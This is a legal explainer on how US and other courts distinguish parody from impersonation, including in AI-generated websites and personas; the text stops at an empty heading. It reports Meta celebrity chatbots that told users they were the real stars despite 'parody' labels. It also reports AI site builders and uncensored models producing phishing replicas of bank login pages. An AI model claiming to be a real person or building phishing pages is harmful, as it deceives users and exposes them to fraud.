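# Parody and impersonation: how the law tells them apart for AI-generated websites, agents and personas

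## What parody and impersonation are, and which laws apply

A parody imitates its target while showing, through its differences, that it is not the target. Impersonation means presenting oneself, a website or a program as someone else, or as speaking for them, in a way that people could believe. Most countries make some legal allowance for parody and punish at least some impersonation. Generative AI (software that produces text, images, voices and code on request) has made both parody and impersonation easy. A dispute over a copied website or voice may fall under trademark law, domain-name rules, fraud and impersonation law, rights in a person's likeness, labelling duties or a social-media platform's terms, and often under several of these at once.

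Three recent cases show the range. In August 2025 Toby Morton, a comedy writer who had worked on *South Park*, bought the address trumpkennedycenter.org, months before trustees added Donald Trump's name to the Kennedy Center, the national arts centre in Washington. According to The Independent's *South Park writer has already purchased 'Trump-Kennedy Center' website domain*, his page opens with a welcome in the solemn tone of an institution, then offers a New Year's performance by "The Epstein Dancers".

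The same month, Reuters' *Meta created flirty chatbots of Taylor Swift, other celebrities without permission* found dozens of celebrity chatbots on Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp. Many carried a "parody" label, yet over several weeks of testing the bots often insisted they were the real stars.

The security firm Proofpoint has observed criminals using Lovable, a tool that builds websites from written instructions, to make sites that pose as banks and steal customers' login details, according to Security MEA's *Cybercriminals Exploit AI Website Creation App For Phishing*.

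Most people wouldn't need legal advice to call Morton's page a joke and the bank page a theft. The chatbots are harder to classify because the company called them parodies but the bots claimed to be genuine.

### The terms

Linguists have long disagreed about how parody differs from related forms. *Analyzing Political Parody in Social Media* (Maronikolakis, Sánchez Villegas and colleagues, 2020) summarises a common account, in which the parodist imitates someone to criticise them to comic effect and makes the imitation obvious. Satire is ridicule of people, institutions or ideas, with or without imitation. A newspaper column mocking bank charges is satire, while a fake bank homepage that charges visitors to read about charges is both satire and parody. An impersonator may copy just as closely as a parodist but hides the imitation.

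A trademark is a name, logo or other sign that identifies the source of a product or service. The shape and look of a product or its packaging can also identify its source, and lawyers call this trade dress. A domain name is an internet address such as peta.org, and a registrar is a company that registers such names. Registrars rely largely on the buyer's word. When Michael Doughney, a former internet executive, registered peta.org in 1995, he told the registrar that he was infringing nobody's rights and that the name was for a non-profit educational organisation called "People Eating Tasty Animals", which did not exist. A lookalike site is a website that copies the name or appearance of another organisation's site, for whatever purpose.

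An AI persona is an AI-run chatbot, voice, avatar or account that presents a consistent character, either invented, such as a shop's virtual assistant, or real, such as Taylor Swift. An AI agent is a system that acts for someone, for example by sending messages, filling in forms or buying things. Permission matters when an agent speaks for someone. An agent that books a restaurant table in its user's name, at the user's request, truthfully speaks for that user. The same agent impersonates a bank if it calls the bank's customers and claims, without the bank's permission, to be from its fraud department.

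### The resemblance paradox

A parody has to resemble its target enough that people recognise it, and differ enough that they do not mistake it for the real thing. American judges have said that a parody must convey two contradictory messages at once: that it is the original, and that it is a parody of the original. This formula comes from a 1989 dispute over a spoof of the Cliffs Notes study guides. Its best-known application to the internet is *People for the Ethical Treatment of Animals v. Michael T. Doughney* (2001), in which the Fourth Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled on Doughney's website, peta.org.

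Doughney's page could hardly have fooled anyone who read it. The title "People Eating Tasty Animals" was at the top in large, bold type, above links to meat, fur and hunting organisations. Further down, a line suggested that lost or offended visitors should "exit immediately", with a link to the real PETA. Doughney therefore asked the court to judge the address and the page together. The judges refused because someone typing peta.org would expect to reach PETA and would learn otherwise only after arriving. In their view, the message that this was PETA came before the message that it was not, so the parody defence failed.

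A web address holds only a few characters, which leaves little room for a joke. If the address alone must show that the site is a parody, a satirist can never use the target's exact name, however obvious the joke is on the page. The argument for judging the address alone is that people type, click or forward it before they have read anything. Courts and domain-name panels still disagree over whether to judge the name alone or together with the content, and the choice decides many cases.

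Resemblance can also help the parodist, because people who know the original well quickly spot what has changed. The same appeals court held in 2007, in a case about "Chewy Vuiton" dog toys, that an effective parody makes confusion less likely, according to Sierra IP Law's *Trademark Parody Examples*. American courts now tend to ask whether the copy evokes the original and whether its humour creates enough contrast to dispel confusion. AIPPI's *Trademarks, Parody, and the First Amendment* describes a trial court that applied this test to "Bad Spaniels", a squeaky dog toy imitating a Jack Daniel's whiskey bottle, and found that it passed.

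Audiences outside court are less attentive than this suggests. In 2020 Twitter allowed parody accounts only if both the account name and the profile description marked them as parody. Even so, Maronikolakis and colleagues report that Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the US House of Representatives, cited a parody tweet in the name of the former general Michael Flynn as if it were real. How much a parody must differ from its target depends on who sees it, for how long, and how strange the target's real conduct already is. A spoof poster looks the same to everyone, but a chatbot writes new sentences for each user. If a bot labelled "parody" tells a user it is the singer it imitates, it removes the one difference that made it a parody.

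### What a complainant has to prove

Legal claims about copying turn on four separate questions, and a copy can come out well on some of them and badly on others.

The central test in trademark law is likelihood of confusion, which means whether an appreciable number of ordinary people would probably mistake who made, runs or endorses something. Courts consider the whole use rather than how exactly one part matches. Someone who sincerely meant a joke can still lose if people would be misled.

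Fraud depends on whether the copier meant to deceive. Intent also matters under the American statute against cybersquatting (registering other people's names as web addresses), which requires a bad-faith intent to profit. In Doughney's case, the evidence of that intent included his own statement to a trade newspaper that if PETA wanted one of his domains, "they should make me an offer". He argued that he had never sought financial gain, but the court rejected the argument.

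Many claims succeed without proof of loss, though fraud cases usually involve loss and anyone who wants damages has to prove it. PETA did not seek damages from Doughney, only an order against him and the transfer of the web address, though it later asked for its legal fees and costs. The judges accepted that people who landed on his page by mistake might stop looking for PETA's own site because they were angry or frustrated, or because they thought it did not exist. Under trademark law, this slight loss was enough to connect his page to PETA's services.

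Finally, a copier may have taken something that belongs to the target even if nobody was fooled. One claim that covers this is dilution by tarnishment, which is harm to a famous trademark's reputation through association with a similar mark. The trademark's owner does not have to show confusion or economic injury. Jack Daniel's brought this claim over the dog toy, whose label replaced "Old No. 7" with "Old No. 2". The trial court found confusion unlikely but still banned the toy because it linked the whiskey with excrement. In August 2026 the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, lifted the ban in *VIP Products, LLC v. Jack Daniel's Properties* because the distiller had not shown that the marks it had proved famous were likely to be harmed.

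The other claim of this type is the right of publicity, which under some laws lets people control commercial use of their name, face or voice. A parody label may help very little against this claim. Mark Lemley, a Stanford law professor, told Reuters that California's law prohibits using someone's name or likeness for commercial advantage, with an exception for material used to create something entirely new. He doubted that Meta's bots qualified for the exception, since they simply used the stars' images. If he is right, a celebrity chatbot could be unlawful even if every user understood that it was a machine.

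Of the opening cases, the fake bank page does badly on every question. The chatbots are most vulnerable for using a star's likeness, and also for causing confusion when a bot claims to be the star. The outcome for Morton's site depends almost entirely on confusion, and so on whether a judge would consider only the web address or the Epstein Dancers too.

### The regimes compared

The table sets out the main bodies of rules in simplified form. Details vary by country and, within the United States, by state. UDRP stands for the Uniform Domain-Name Dispute-Resolution Policy, under which private panels can order a domain name transferred or cancelled.

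| Regime | Who can complain | Who decides | What the complainant must show | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trademark law | The trademark's owner | A civil court | Likely confusion; for a famous mark, likely harm to its distinctiveness or reputation | An order to stop, sometimes damages; in cybersquatting cases, transfer of the domain name |
| Domain-name panels (UDRP) | A trademark owner | One or three private panellists | A name identical or confusingly similar to the mark; a holder with no right or legitimate interest in it; registration and use in bad faith | Transfer or cancellation of the name, and no money |
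| Anti-impersonation and fraud rules | Regulators and prosecutors; under some laws the victim | Courts and agencies | A false claim to be, or to speak for, someone else; for fraud, also intent to deceive | Orders to stop, refunds, fines, prison |
| Likeness rights | The person copied; under some laws their heirs | A civil court | Use of a name, face or voice without consent, usually for commercial gain | An order to stop, damages |
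| Labelling duties | Usually a regulator, sometimes after a complaint from the public | The regulator, with appeal to a court | A missing or inadequate notice that content is AI-made or that a chatbot is a machine | Fines, an order to add the notice |
| Platform rules | Any user, often the person or brand copied | The platform's staff and software | A breach of the platform's terms, such as an unmarked parody account | Removal, suspension or a label |

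Some disputes are settled by who has the right to complain, before anyone considers whether the work is parody. A trademark claim requires a trademark, and it is not clear that anyone owns one in "Trump Kennedy Center". The judge who reversed the renaming in May 2026 also ordered the withdrawal of all trademark applications for that name, according to *Court Reverses Unlawful Renaming and Halts Shutdown of Kennedy Center* (2026), from the office of Rep. Joyce Beatty, who brought the lawsuit. In August, NPR's *Beatty files emergency request to stop Trump's name from returning* reported that the trustees were planning to put Trump's name back on the building. The centre may still have rights in its older name, which Morton's web address also contains.

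A domain-name panel can transfer an address but has no power over the page behind it. Losing the address may do little to stop a determined satirist. When the registrar froze peta.org in 1996 after PETA complained, Doughney put the same page up at another address and added a disclaimer. That was still a good result for PETA, which wanted its name back. But a bank whose customers are typing passwords into a fake page needs the page offline within hours, so it will usually go to the hosting company or the registrar before it goes to a judge.

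Parody is seldom a complete defence under any of these laws. More often it keeps the complainant from proving one element, such as confusion or bad faith. The U.S. Supreme Court confirmed this for American trademark law in *Jack Daniel's Properties, Inc. v. VIP Products LLC* (2023), an earlier round of the dog-toy dispute. A seller who uses a parody as the brand for its own goods (source-identifying use) faces the ordinary confusion test, although the parody may count in the seller's favour when the court applies it.

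Likeness and impersonation law is changing fastest. *Is This Real?*, a September 2026 survey from the law firm Wiley, reports that American states are increasingly adopting civil and criminal liability for AI-made copies of a person's identity, in addition to the older right of publicity. It treats copying election candidates as a separate and rapidly growing area of law, with statutes in New York, New Hampshire and New Jersey. The survey describes companies as possible offenders when their voice agents or avatars copy a real person, and as possible victims when someone copies their executives.

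### What generation changes

For most of the web's history, making a convincing copy of a bank's login page took either programming skill or a ready-made criminal kit, so the quality of the copy was itself evidence of intent. *Okta observes v0 AI tool used to build phishing sites* (Bordjiba and De la Hoz, July 2025) described criminals producing replicas of real sign-in pages from simple text prompts, and warned organisations to stop relying on staff to spot imperfect imitations. *VibeScams* (Rubín, Kramár and Zíka, 2025) reports that some website builders can recreate an entire site from one screenshot. A perfect copy on the first attempt is still far from guaranteed. When *PhishGen* (Ji, Kim and colleagues, 2026) had people compare pages from fourteen AI models with the originals, the average likeness was 2 out of 5, with commercial models coming closest. But closeness is now weaker evidence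 of intent, because a satirist may end up with an exact replica by default and a thief may have spent no longer making one. Judges and panels will have to give more weight to what the copier added or left out, and to what the page does with a password that someone enters. The instructions given to the software may also help, though not reliably. Among the uncensored models tested in *PhishGen*, prompts that openly asked for a phishing site produced pages of much the same likeness as prompts that left the word out.

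## When a parody infringes a trademark in American law

In a trademark case, American judges weigh several factors, including how closely someone copied and what they meant by it. The federal trademark statute, the Lanham Act, forbids commercial use of a sign in a way that is likely to cause confusion, but gives little guidance on how to judge that likelihood. The federal appeals courts have therefore written their own lists of factors, which overlap heavily. The Ninth Circuit, which covers California and eight other western states, uses eight, known as the *Sleekcraft* factors after a 1979 dispute between two motorboat makers. No single factor is decisive, and courts don't add them up into a score. The trademark's owner must persuade the court that confusion is more likely than not.

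### The factors, and what a joke does to them

A mark's strength is how readily the public takes it for a brand. Words unrelated to the product start out strong, so "Converse" gets a high degree of protection on shoes (Federal Bar Association, 2017). A name that merely describes the goods starts out weak and gains strength only as the public learns it. The Supreme Court is due to consider whether a judge or a jury should rate a mark's inherent strength, according to Law360's *5 TM Cases & 1 Strategy To Watch In 2026's Second Half* (2026).

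Courts normally give stronger marks wider protection, on the theory that people who see a famous name everywhere will assume its owner is behind anything similar. Beebe and Hemphill (2017), in *The Scope of Strong Marks*, point to an opposite intuition. The average person has seen the Coca-Cola logo so often that they would probably notice even a slight change to it.

Judges compare the look, sound and meaning of the two signs as buyers would encounter them, which is seldom side by side. They then consider how close the goods are, since a bakery and a law firm can share a name more safely than two bakeries can. The Ninth Circuit also considers whether both parties sell through the same channels and whether either is likely to expand into the other's business.

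Evidence of actual confusion, such as customers complaining to the wrong company, counts heavily, but a claim can succeed without it. Intent matters because a newcomer who copies a mark on purpose presumably expects the copying to confuse buyers. How carefully buyers look depends on the price and the occasion, and they look harder at a car than at a packet of gum.

If a judge applies this list mechanically, a parodist tends to lose, because the target is famous, the copy is close and the copying was deliberate. Judge Stephen McNamee of the federal trial court in Arizona reached that result in 2018, when he first decided the "Bad Spaniels" dog toy case. In January 2025, he found confusion unlikely on the same trial record.

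VIP, the toy's maker, undoubtedly copied the Jack Daniel's bottle, and *VIP Products LLC v. Jack Daniel's Properties Incorporated* (U.S. District Court for the District of Arizona, 2025) describes how. The company's president thought of the name. His designer, Elle Phillips, kept a bottle of Jack Daniel's from her liquor cabinet on her desk while she sketched, and wanted her drawing to come close to matching it. The toy kept the square bottle, ribbed neck, arched lettering, filigree border and black-and-white colours.

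In 2025 Judge McNamee reversed the effect of the mark's strength and the similarity between the marks. Internet and Technology Law's *Bad Spaniels III* reports that he counted both in VIP's favour, because a parody depends on people recognising its target and the jokes on the label distinguished VIP's product from that target.

He also changed his approach to intent. In 2018 he counted VIP's intent to profit from the distiller's fame against the company. In 2025 he asked whether VIP meant to deceive and found that it meant to make a joke, according to *Out of the Doghouse?* (2025), an analysis by the law firm Venable. VIP had already told the court, in a filing reprinted in the *Joint Appendix* (2023), that it had deliberately included differences, among them a disclaimer on the packaging.

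VIP's win on confusion was narrower than Venable suggests in reporting that every factor favoured it. Soule's *Bad Spaniels on Remand* quotes the judge's remark that "neither party seizes a runaway victory". The judge started from the premise that a successful parody is unlikely to confuse, and Jack Daniel's failed to prove otherwise.

Jack Daniel's also argued that the toy had to ridicule the whiskey in some way to count as a parody. McNamee disagreed, and accepted any humorous contrast with the famous brand. The Seventh Circuit used a stricter definition in *Nike v. "Just Did It" Enterprises* (1993), describing parody as close imitation that makes the original's style ridiculous. Under that definition, someone who borrows a bank's web design to make jokes about a politician may not be parodying the bank.

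### Measuring confusion

In the most common type of confusion survey, named after a 1976 case about Ever-Ready electrical goods, interviewers show the disputed product to likely buyers and ask who makes it, whether the maker needed anyone's approval, and why they think so. A control group sees a version without the disputed features. Some people in the control group will still name the trademark's owner, because they are guessing or because it is the best-known company in the field, so researchers subtract their share from the test group's. If 35% of the test group and 10% of the control group name the owner, net confusion is 25%.

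No statute sets how much confusion a survey must show. Courts usually treat net confusion of 25% or more as solid support for the trademark owner, and figures below 10% as evidence against the owner. The weight of results in between depends on the rest of the case. In 1980, a federal appeals court considered a figure of about 15% strong evidence against a Texas car-repair business that had used the name "Texon", which Exxon said was too close to its own.

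A control for a parody is hard to design. Removing the distinctive bottle shape, the label and the pun from Bad Spaniels leaves a plain rubber bottle that does not bring Jack Daniel's to mind. The difference between the two groups then partly measures how many people recognised the target, which they must do for the parody to work.

Jack Daniel's commissioned a survey that estimated the toy would confuse 29% of potential buyers. Keyes (2025), in *Jack Daniel's Remand, Part I*, notes that the same judge gave this figure "prevailing weight" in 2018 and "little weight" in 2025. The judge changed course because of a separate opinion that Justice Sonia Sotomayor wrote when the case reached the Supreme Court in 2023. She observed that some respondents linked the toy to the distiller only because they assumed that anyone making such a toy must get permission. That assumption is legally wrong, and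 it doesn't necessarily show that the toy misled them. She warned that if courts relied on such answers, brands rich enough to commission surveys would gain "an effective veto over mockery".

Keyes thinks there are compelling arguments against Sotomayor's view. The Lanham Act covers mistakes about sponsorship and approval as well as about manufacture, and a buyer who wrongly believes that Jack Daniel's approved the toy has made such a mistake, whatever the reason. But counting that mistake is circular, because if the public believes that every parody needs permission, and courts treat that belief as confusion, then every parody will need permission. Sotomayor would treat surveys as one piece of evidence among several. That seems right for parody, provided that researchers record respondents' reasons as well as the percentage who were confused.

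### *Rogers v. Grimaldi* and its limits

Until 2023, many parodists could hope to avoid the likelihood-of-confusion factors altogether by relying on *Rogers v. Grimaldi* (1989). Ginger Rogers had sued over Federico Fellini's film *Ginger and Fred* (1986), which is about two Italian dancers who had made a living by imitating her and Fred Astaire. She had survey evidence that some people would think she was involved in the film, but the Second Circuit ruled against her. The court saw the title as part of the artist's expression and thought that the slight risk of misunderstanding did not justify suppressing it.

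Under the *Rogers* test, a trademark owner can win against an expressive work only if the use of the mark has no artistic relevance to the work or explicitly misleads people about the work's source or content. A false "authorised by" line is explicitly misleading, but a title that merely makes some people wonder about either is not.

Other courts adopted the test and extended it beyond titles. In 2002 the Ninth Circuit used it to protect the pop song "Barbie Girl" against Mattel, the doll's maker. In 2020 the same court applied it to Bad Spaniels because the toy conveyed a humorous message. McNamee then had to rule for VIP, although he had found at trial that buyers were likely to be confused.

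The U.S. Supreme Court unanimously rejected that extension because VIP was using its joke as a brand. VIP had conceded that the Bad Spaniels name and the toy's appearance identified its own product. Justice Elena Kagan reasoned that confusion about source is most likely when someone uses another company's trademark as a trademark, and that the First Amendment does not require a preliminary filter in such cases. She added that if a humorous message were enough to trigger *Rogers*, few trademark cases would ever reach the ordinary test.

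She wrote that a parody's humor can still count in that test, because consumers are less likely to think that a company is mocking itself. This assumption is safer for whiskey than for fashion. Gucci has sold designs with its own name deliberately misspelled, and a shopper who knows that might reasonably mistake a spoof for an official product.

The decision also limited parody as a defence to dilution claims. The Lanham Act exempts parody from these claims, but not when the parodist uses the famous mark to identify the source of its own goods. The Ninth Circuit had avoided that limit by treating any parody as "non-commercial use", a separate exemption. The justices rejected this reading because it would make the limit meaningless. A comment in the *Harvard Law Review* argues that the Court misread the non-commercial exemption, and sees the ruling as part of a long expansion of brand owners'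 power over speech they dislike. Dogan and Lemley's *Parody as Brand*, written before the ruling, found a surprising number of cases in which courts held obvious parodies illegal, and found the problem worst where the parody served as a product's brand.

It is uncertain how much of *Rogers* survives. The justices did not decide whether the test is sound when the defendant does not use the mark as a brand. Justice Neil Gorsuch, joined by two colleagues, doubted that it was correct in every respect and told lower courts to handle it "with care", according to the Federalist Society's summary. Jenner & Block's *Unpacking the Supreme Court's Decision in Jack Daniel's* notes that the ruling left open when films, songs and books can still claim protection.

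The Ninth Circuit is now considering that question. Pepperdine University, whose sports teams are called the Waves, is suing Netflix over a comedy series about a fictional basketball team of the same name. Hartline (2026), in *It's Time for the Ninth Circuit to Rein In the Rogers Test*, wants the court to narrow the test further. A fictional team's name in a series looks much more like Fellini's title than like a label on a dog toy. If the court nevertheless decides that Netflix used the name as a brand, satirical websites with their own names will have little chance of relying on *Rogers*.

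### Tarnishment, and how the dog-toy case ended

VIP lost in 2025 despite avoiding confusion, because Jack Daniel's had also sued for tarnishment, a form of dilution. The Supreme Court read the dilution statute in 2003 as requiring proof of actual harm, but Congress amended the statute in 2006 so that likely harm is enough.

In finding such harm likely, McNamee relied mainly on Itamar Simonson, a Stanford marketing professor whom Jack Daniel's had hired. Simonson used the associative network model, which holds that people remember a brand as a web of linked words, images and feelings. He argued that the toy linked Jack Daniel's to excrement, and that research shows people feel disgust towards food and drink they associate with excrement. VIP presented four focus groups whose members came away with a favourable view of the whiskey, but McNamee gave this evidence little weight because the moderator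 had told participants at the start that the toy was a spoof.

He acknowledged that the result was odd. The toilet jokes that kept buyers from confusing the toy with the whiskey also made the toy unlawful. If that were the general rule, a cruder and more obvious parody of a famous brand would be more likely to defeat an infringement claim but lose a tarnishment claim.

On 4 August 2026 the Ninth Circuit ended that position, at least in the western states, in *VIP Prods., LLC v. United States & Jack Daniel's Properties, Inc* (2026). The three judges vacated the ban and ordered judgment for VIP.

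The appeals judges first considered fame. A mark qualifies only if it is a household name across the United States, like Kodak or Tiffany, and being well known in a niche is not enough. McNamee had treated the distiller's marks as a group, but the appeals judges held that the owner has to prove fame separately for each mark. Jack Daniel's had proved fame for its name and for the registered look of its product, but not for "Old No. 7". The judges therefore excluded the toy's "Old No. 2", which imitates that mark, from the tarnishment analysis. They also excluded "43% POO BY VOL." because the line it imitates, about alcohol content, is not a trademark.

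That left the name "Bad Spaniels" and the toy's overall appearance, and Jack Daniel's had conceded that neither was offensive in itself. A harmless-looking mark can still tarnish a famous one if it is used on, for example, pornography, illegal goods or shoddy products. But the owner has to show that the association is likely to damage the famous mark's reputation, and the judges held that it is not enough for people to connect the two.

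Simonson had not studied how anyone reacted to Bad Spaniels. His research concerned food and drink in general, and he said it did not matter whether the excrement joke appeared on this toy or on some other product. The judges saw no evidence that the joke would disgust people as much on a dog toy as on a drink, and they called his contrary opinion "pure conjecture".

His model also did not account for the toy being an obvious joke. The Supreme Court had held that a parody used as a brand gets no automatic exemption from dilution law. But the Ninth Circuit held that judges may still consider the parody when deciding whether harm is likely, because people who recognise a joke are less likely to think worse of its target.

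Lawyers disagree about how far the ruling reaches. The Trademark Lawyer's *The Long Voyage Home* (2026) presents it as raising the burden on any owner who claims that an obvious parody tarnished its mark. The opinion is more cautious. It calls parody a relevant factor, and its passage about an increased burden quotes an earlier case on blurring, a different kind of dilution in which a famous mark gradually loses its distinctiveness. The judges also did not require expert evidence in every case. They examined Simonson's testimony closely because Jack Daniel's had rested its case on it.

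Goldman, in *It's Hard for Parodic Products to Tarnish Famous Trademarks*, objects that the judges never defined when a sign is tarnishing on its face, so it is unclear whether "Pooping Spaniels" would have lost. He also objects that they said little about the toy's overall appearance, which was arguably its closest imitation. He thinks a couple of extra survey questions could fill the gap in the evidence, but he still expects trademark owners to struggle if courts keep analyzing each element of a parody separately. His objection about appearance matters most for websites, where more of the imitation is usually in the layout than in the name.

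Brannen (2026) notes in *Dog Toy Maker Has Its Day with Ninth Circuit Trademark Decision* that this win rests on narrower grounds than the one in 2020. VIP had also argued that the ban on tarnishment violates free speech because it penalises unflattering messages. The judges did not need to decide that argument, so another parodist can raise it.

In 2007 the Fourth Circuit decided a similar case, *Louis Vuitton v. Haute Diggity Dog*, without using *Rogers*. The toy was a small plush handbag called "Chewy Vuiton", with the letters "CV" in place of Louis Vuitton's "LV". The maker used the joke as a brand, just as VIP did, and the court applied the ordinary likelihood-of-confusion factors. It found that the fame of Louis Vuitton's handbags helped people see the joke. Total Retail's *Who's Laughing Now?* adds that the sales channels mattered too, since the toys were sold in pet shops and online,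 not on Park Avenue.

Louis Vuitton's tarnishment claim was weak. The company suggested that a dog might choke on a toy and so damage the brand's reputation, but had no evidence that this had happened or was likely to. Bad Spaniels was a harder case because the toy's jokes were about excrement and Jack Daniel's sells a drink. Both appeals courts nevertheless required evidence of harm and let the joke count in the parodist's favour.

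### One copied website in three versions

Suppose Larkmere Water is a private water company serving a few American counties. After a summer of burst mains, a customer gives an AI website builder a screenshot of the company's homepage and asks for a copy. She changes the name to "Leakmere Water" and rewrites the text. The headline reads "more than half our water reaches someone". One version of the page is only a joke. Another sells mugs and T-shirts with the Leakmere logo. A third has a form headed "Claim your refund" that collects names, addresses and account numbers.

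| Factor | Joke page | Merchandise page | Sign-up page |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strength of the mark | Local people know Larkmere, so they get the joke | Buyers elsewhere may not know that there is a real company | Local people know Larkmere and trust it with their details |
| Similarity | Same design, altered name and text | Same design, with the altered name on the goods | Same design; someone who goes straight to the form may miss the jokes |
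| Closeness of goods | Satire and water supply are far apart | Mugs and water supply are far apart, unless Larkmere sells mugs | Apparently the same service, for the same customers |
| Actual confusion | Angry calls to Larkmere about the headline | Buyers who ask Larkmere where their order is | Real account numbers typed into the form |
| Intent | Jokes, with nothing to gain from a mistake | Jokes and profit, which is not the same as deceit | Hard to explain as a joke if the data has any value |
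| Buyer care | Low, because people glance and share | Modest, though buyers do look at the product | Low, because a customer who wants a refund is in a hurry |

The joke page may fall outside the Lanham Act if a court treats it as non-commercial. If the Act does apply, the satirist can argue that *Rogers* protects her, because "Leakmere" is the title of a satirical piece and not her brand. Her greatest risk is that a tool that copies a whole page may also copy the footer, with "© Larkmere Water" and perhaps the words "official site", and she may not notice. *Rogers* does not protect explicit false statements like these about who is behind the page.

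The merchandise page is close to Bad Spaniels. The logo on the mugs identifies her goods, so *Rogers* does not protect her and the ordinary likelihood-of-confusion factors apply, with the parody counting in her favour. Larkmere could commission a confusion survey that shows a control group the same jokes in a neutral design. She cannot be sued for dilution under federal law, as VIP was, because a regional water company is not a household name. But a buyer in another state who has never heard of Larkmere cannot recognise the parody, and may take Leakmere for an ordinary brand with a strange name. That buyer is also unlikely to think that Larkmere made the mug.

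The satirist would probably lose a trademark case over the sign-up page. Every form completed with a genuine account number is evidence that somebody believed the page. That person might have noticed the jokes later, but the satirist already had the data by then. The form's heading matters a good deal, though. If the heading read "More leaks by email" and the form asked only for an email address, the page would look much more like the plain joke. Fraud and impersonation laws could also apply to the refund form, whatever a trademark court decided.

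### The factors that AI copying weakens

Similarity still helps a judge predict what buyers will think, since a perfect replica confuses people however it was made. But when AI does the copying, similarity is weaker evidence of what the copier intended. Elle Phillips chose which features to carry over from the bottle on her desk, so a court could examine each choice. The Leakmere satirist may have chosen only the new name and the new text.

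A replica also lacks the flaws, such as clumsy fonts or a missing menu, that usually showed visitors something was wrong with a hand-made spoof, even if the parodist never planned them. Only the deliberate jokes can alert visitors to a replica. Under the test that McNamee borrowed from the Chewy Vuiton case, it therefore matters more how early visitors meet the humour and how hard it is to miss, which is a reason to put the best joke in the headline when the design is left unchanged.

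McNamee's second decision had already weakened copying as evidence of intent to deceive, because it distinguished wanting to exploit a famous mark from wanting to deceive people. For an AI-made page, better evidence would be the edits the user made after the first draft, whether she removed the copied footer when she saw it, and what she did when the first confused person wrote to her.

Surveys also become harder to use, because an interviewer has to show every respondent the same thing. That is easy with a dog toy that stayed on sale for years, but not with a site that changes its wording for each visitor or disappears within a week. Few companies will pay for a survey of a page that no longer exists, so in many of these disputes judges will have only screenshots, complaints and their own sense of what ordinary people would notice.

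The remaining factors are more reliable, because software does not change how well the public knows a name, how close the two parties' goods are, or how carefully people read before they click. In the Larkmere example, these factors distinguish the refund form from the mugs quite well, even though the two pages look the same.

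## Non-commercial parody and protest in American, Canadian and European courts

Larkmere's satirist sells nothing on her joke page. In the United States, whether trademark law still applies to it depends partly on which court hears the case. The Lanham Act covers the use of a mark "in connection with" goods or services, and judges disagree about how loose that connection can be. Canadian and European judges apply different statutes, and some have ruled against critics who earned nothing from the copying.

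### What counts as commerce

The American rules on dilution exempt non-commercial use, but the rules on confusion do not use the term "non-commercial". In *Lamparello v. Falwell*, Judge Diana Motz (2005) described how federal appeals courts had interpreted the confusion rules. The Sixth and Ninth Circuits limited them to commercial speech, which roughly means speech that proposes a sale. The Second Circuit read "services" broadly to include civic benefits that a group provides for free.

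The Fourth Circuit also took a broad view in 2001, in PETA's case against Michael Doughney, reasoning in part that his page kept people from PETA's own services. The page also carried more than thirty links to commercial sites, according to IT Law Wiki's *PETA v. Doughney*.

Christopher Lamparello ran a website criticising Jerry Falwell, a nationally known American minister. For a time, the site recommended a book and linked to its page on Amazon. The trial judge decided that this made the site commercial enough for trademark law to apply, according to Public Citizen, the advocacy group whose lawyers represented Lamparello. The appeals court ruled for him on other grounds and left the question open. If a satirist lets a website builder fill an empty sidebar with a shop or paid links, her target can argue that her site is commercial too.

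### Judging the name alone, or the name with the page

The Fourth Circuit rejected Doughney's parody defence because it saw "no suggestion of a parody" in the address peta.org itself, as The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Animal Group Wins Case Against Parody Site* reported. Four years later the same court appeared to take the opposite view in a case about fallwell.com. Lamparello had registered that address in 1999, after hearing Falwell give an interview about gay people that Lamparello found offensive. His site argued that Falwell misread the Bible. A prominent notice on the homepage denied any affiliation with Falwell and linked to Falwell's site, falwell.com. Lamparello's site had about 200 visits a day and Falwell's had 9,000, and both sides agreed that Lamparello's had no measurable effect on Falwell's traffic. The trial judge nevertheless ordered Lamparello to hand over the address.

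Motz and her two colleagues reversed that order. They held that a court must consider a domain name together with the content of the site, and that nobody who glanced at this site would think Falwell had sponsored an attack on himself. Falwell had offered evidence that people contacted his ministry to report the site. The judges thought it helped Lamparello, since those people had quickly realised that Falwell was not responsible for the site.

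Motz distinguished Doughney's case by saying that it only set the limits of the parody defence, but this is not wholly convincing. The earlier judges accepted that Doughney's page was clearly unrelated to PETA, so if they had judged the name and the page together, he would have had a strong argument that nobody was confused. The facts may explain the two results better than the doctrine does. Doughney took PETA's exact name and invited an offer for it, while Lamparello took a misspelling of Falwell's name and wanted only to criticise him.

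Under the two rulings, a defendant who relies on parody may have to show that the joke is visible in the web address. Lamparello's site was earnest criticism without parody, yet the court considered all of it. A satirist in the Fourth Circuit therefore does better to argue that nobody was confused, and to mention the humour as one reason why.

Motz also counted it in Lamparello's favor that his site looked nothing like Falwell's. A satirist who has an AI tool copy the target's homepage loses that advantage, even if she writes all the text herself.

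### Initial-interest confusion

Falwell's fallback argument relied on initial-interest confusion, a mistake that draws someone in and clears up before they buy anything. The Ninth Circuit applied the idea to the web in 1999, in a dispute between two companies in the film and video business. It compared using another company's trademark in a page's metatags (hidden keywords that search engines read) to putting up a road sign that advertises one video shop but directs drivers to a rival's. Drivers realise the mistake when they arrive, but some rent from the rival anyway because it is there. Falwell said that people who misspelled his name gave Lamparello an audience that Lamparello had not earned.

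Motz replied that the Fourth Circuit had never adopted the doctrine, and that it would not help Falwell even if it had. Appeals courts that followed the Ninth Circuit had imposed liability for web uses only when one business used another's mark for its own financial gain. A critic who sells nothing may attract visitors with the mark, but does not divert them to a competing product. She added that applying the doctrine to critics' sites would let trademark owners shield themselves from criticism. *Gripers 1, Initial Interest Confusion 0* (2005), on Eric Goldman's blog, welcomed the ruling for confronting a doctrine that many other courts had avoided.

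*Commerce Versus Commentary* (Lipton, 2006) collects other scholars' complaints that the doctrine has no rigorous definition and that some courts have used it against almost any site that briefly diverts visitors. The comparison with a misleading road sign is also weak, because a misled driver has to find the way back to the motorway, while a web user can just press the back button.

Two arguments favor the trademark owner. Only one person can hold a given domain name at a time, as Lipton notes, so a critic who registers the exact name keeps the owner from using it for as long as the registration lasts. Some pages, like Leakmere's refund form, also take something from visitors before they realize their mistake. Initial-interest confusion is a much better reason to stop that form than to stop fallwell.com.

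### The Anticybersquatting Act

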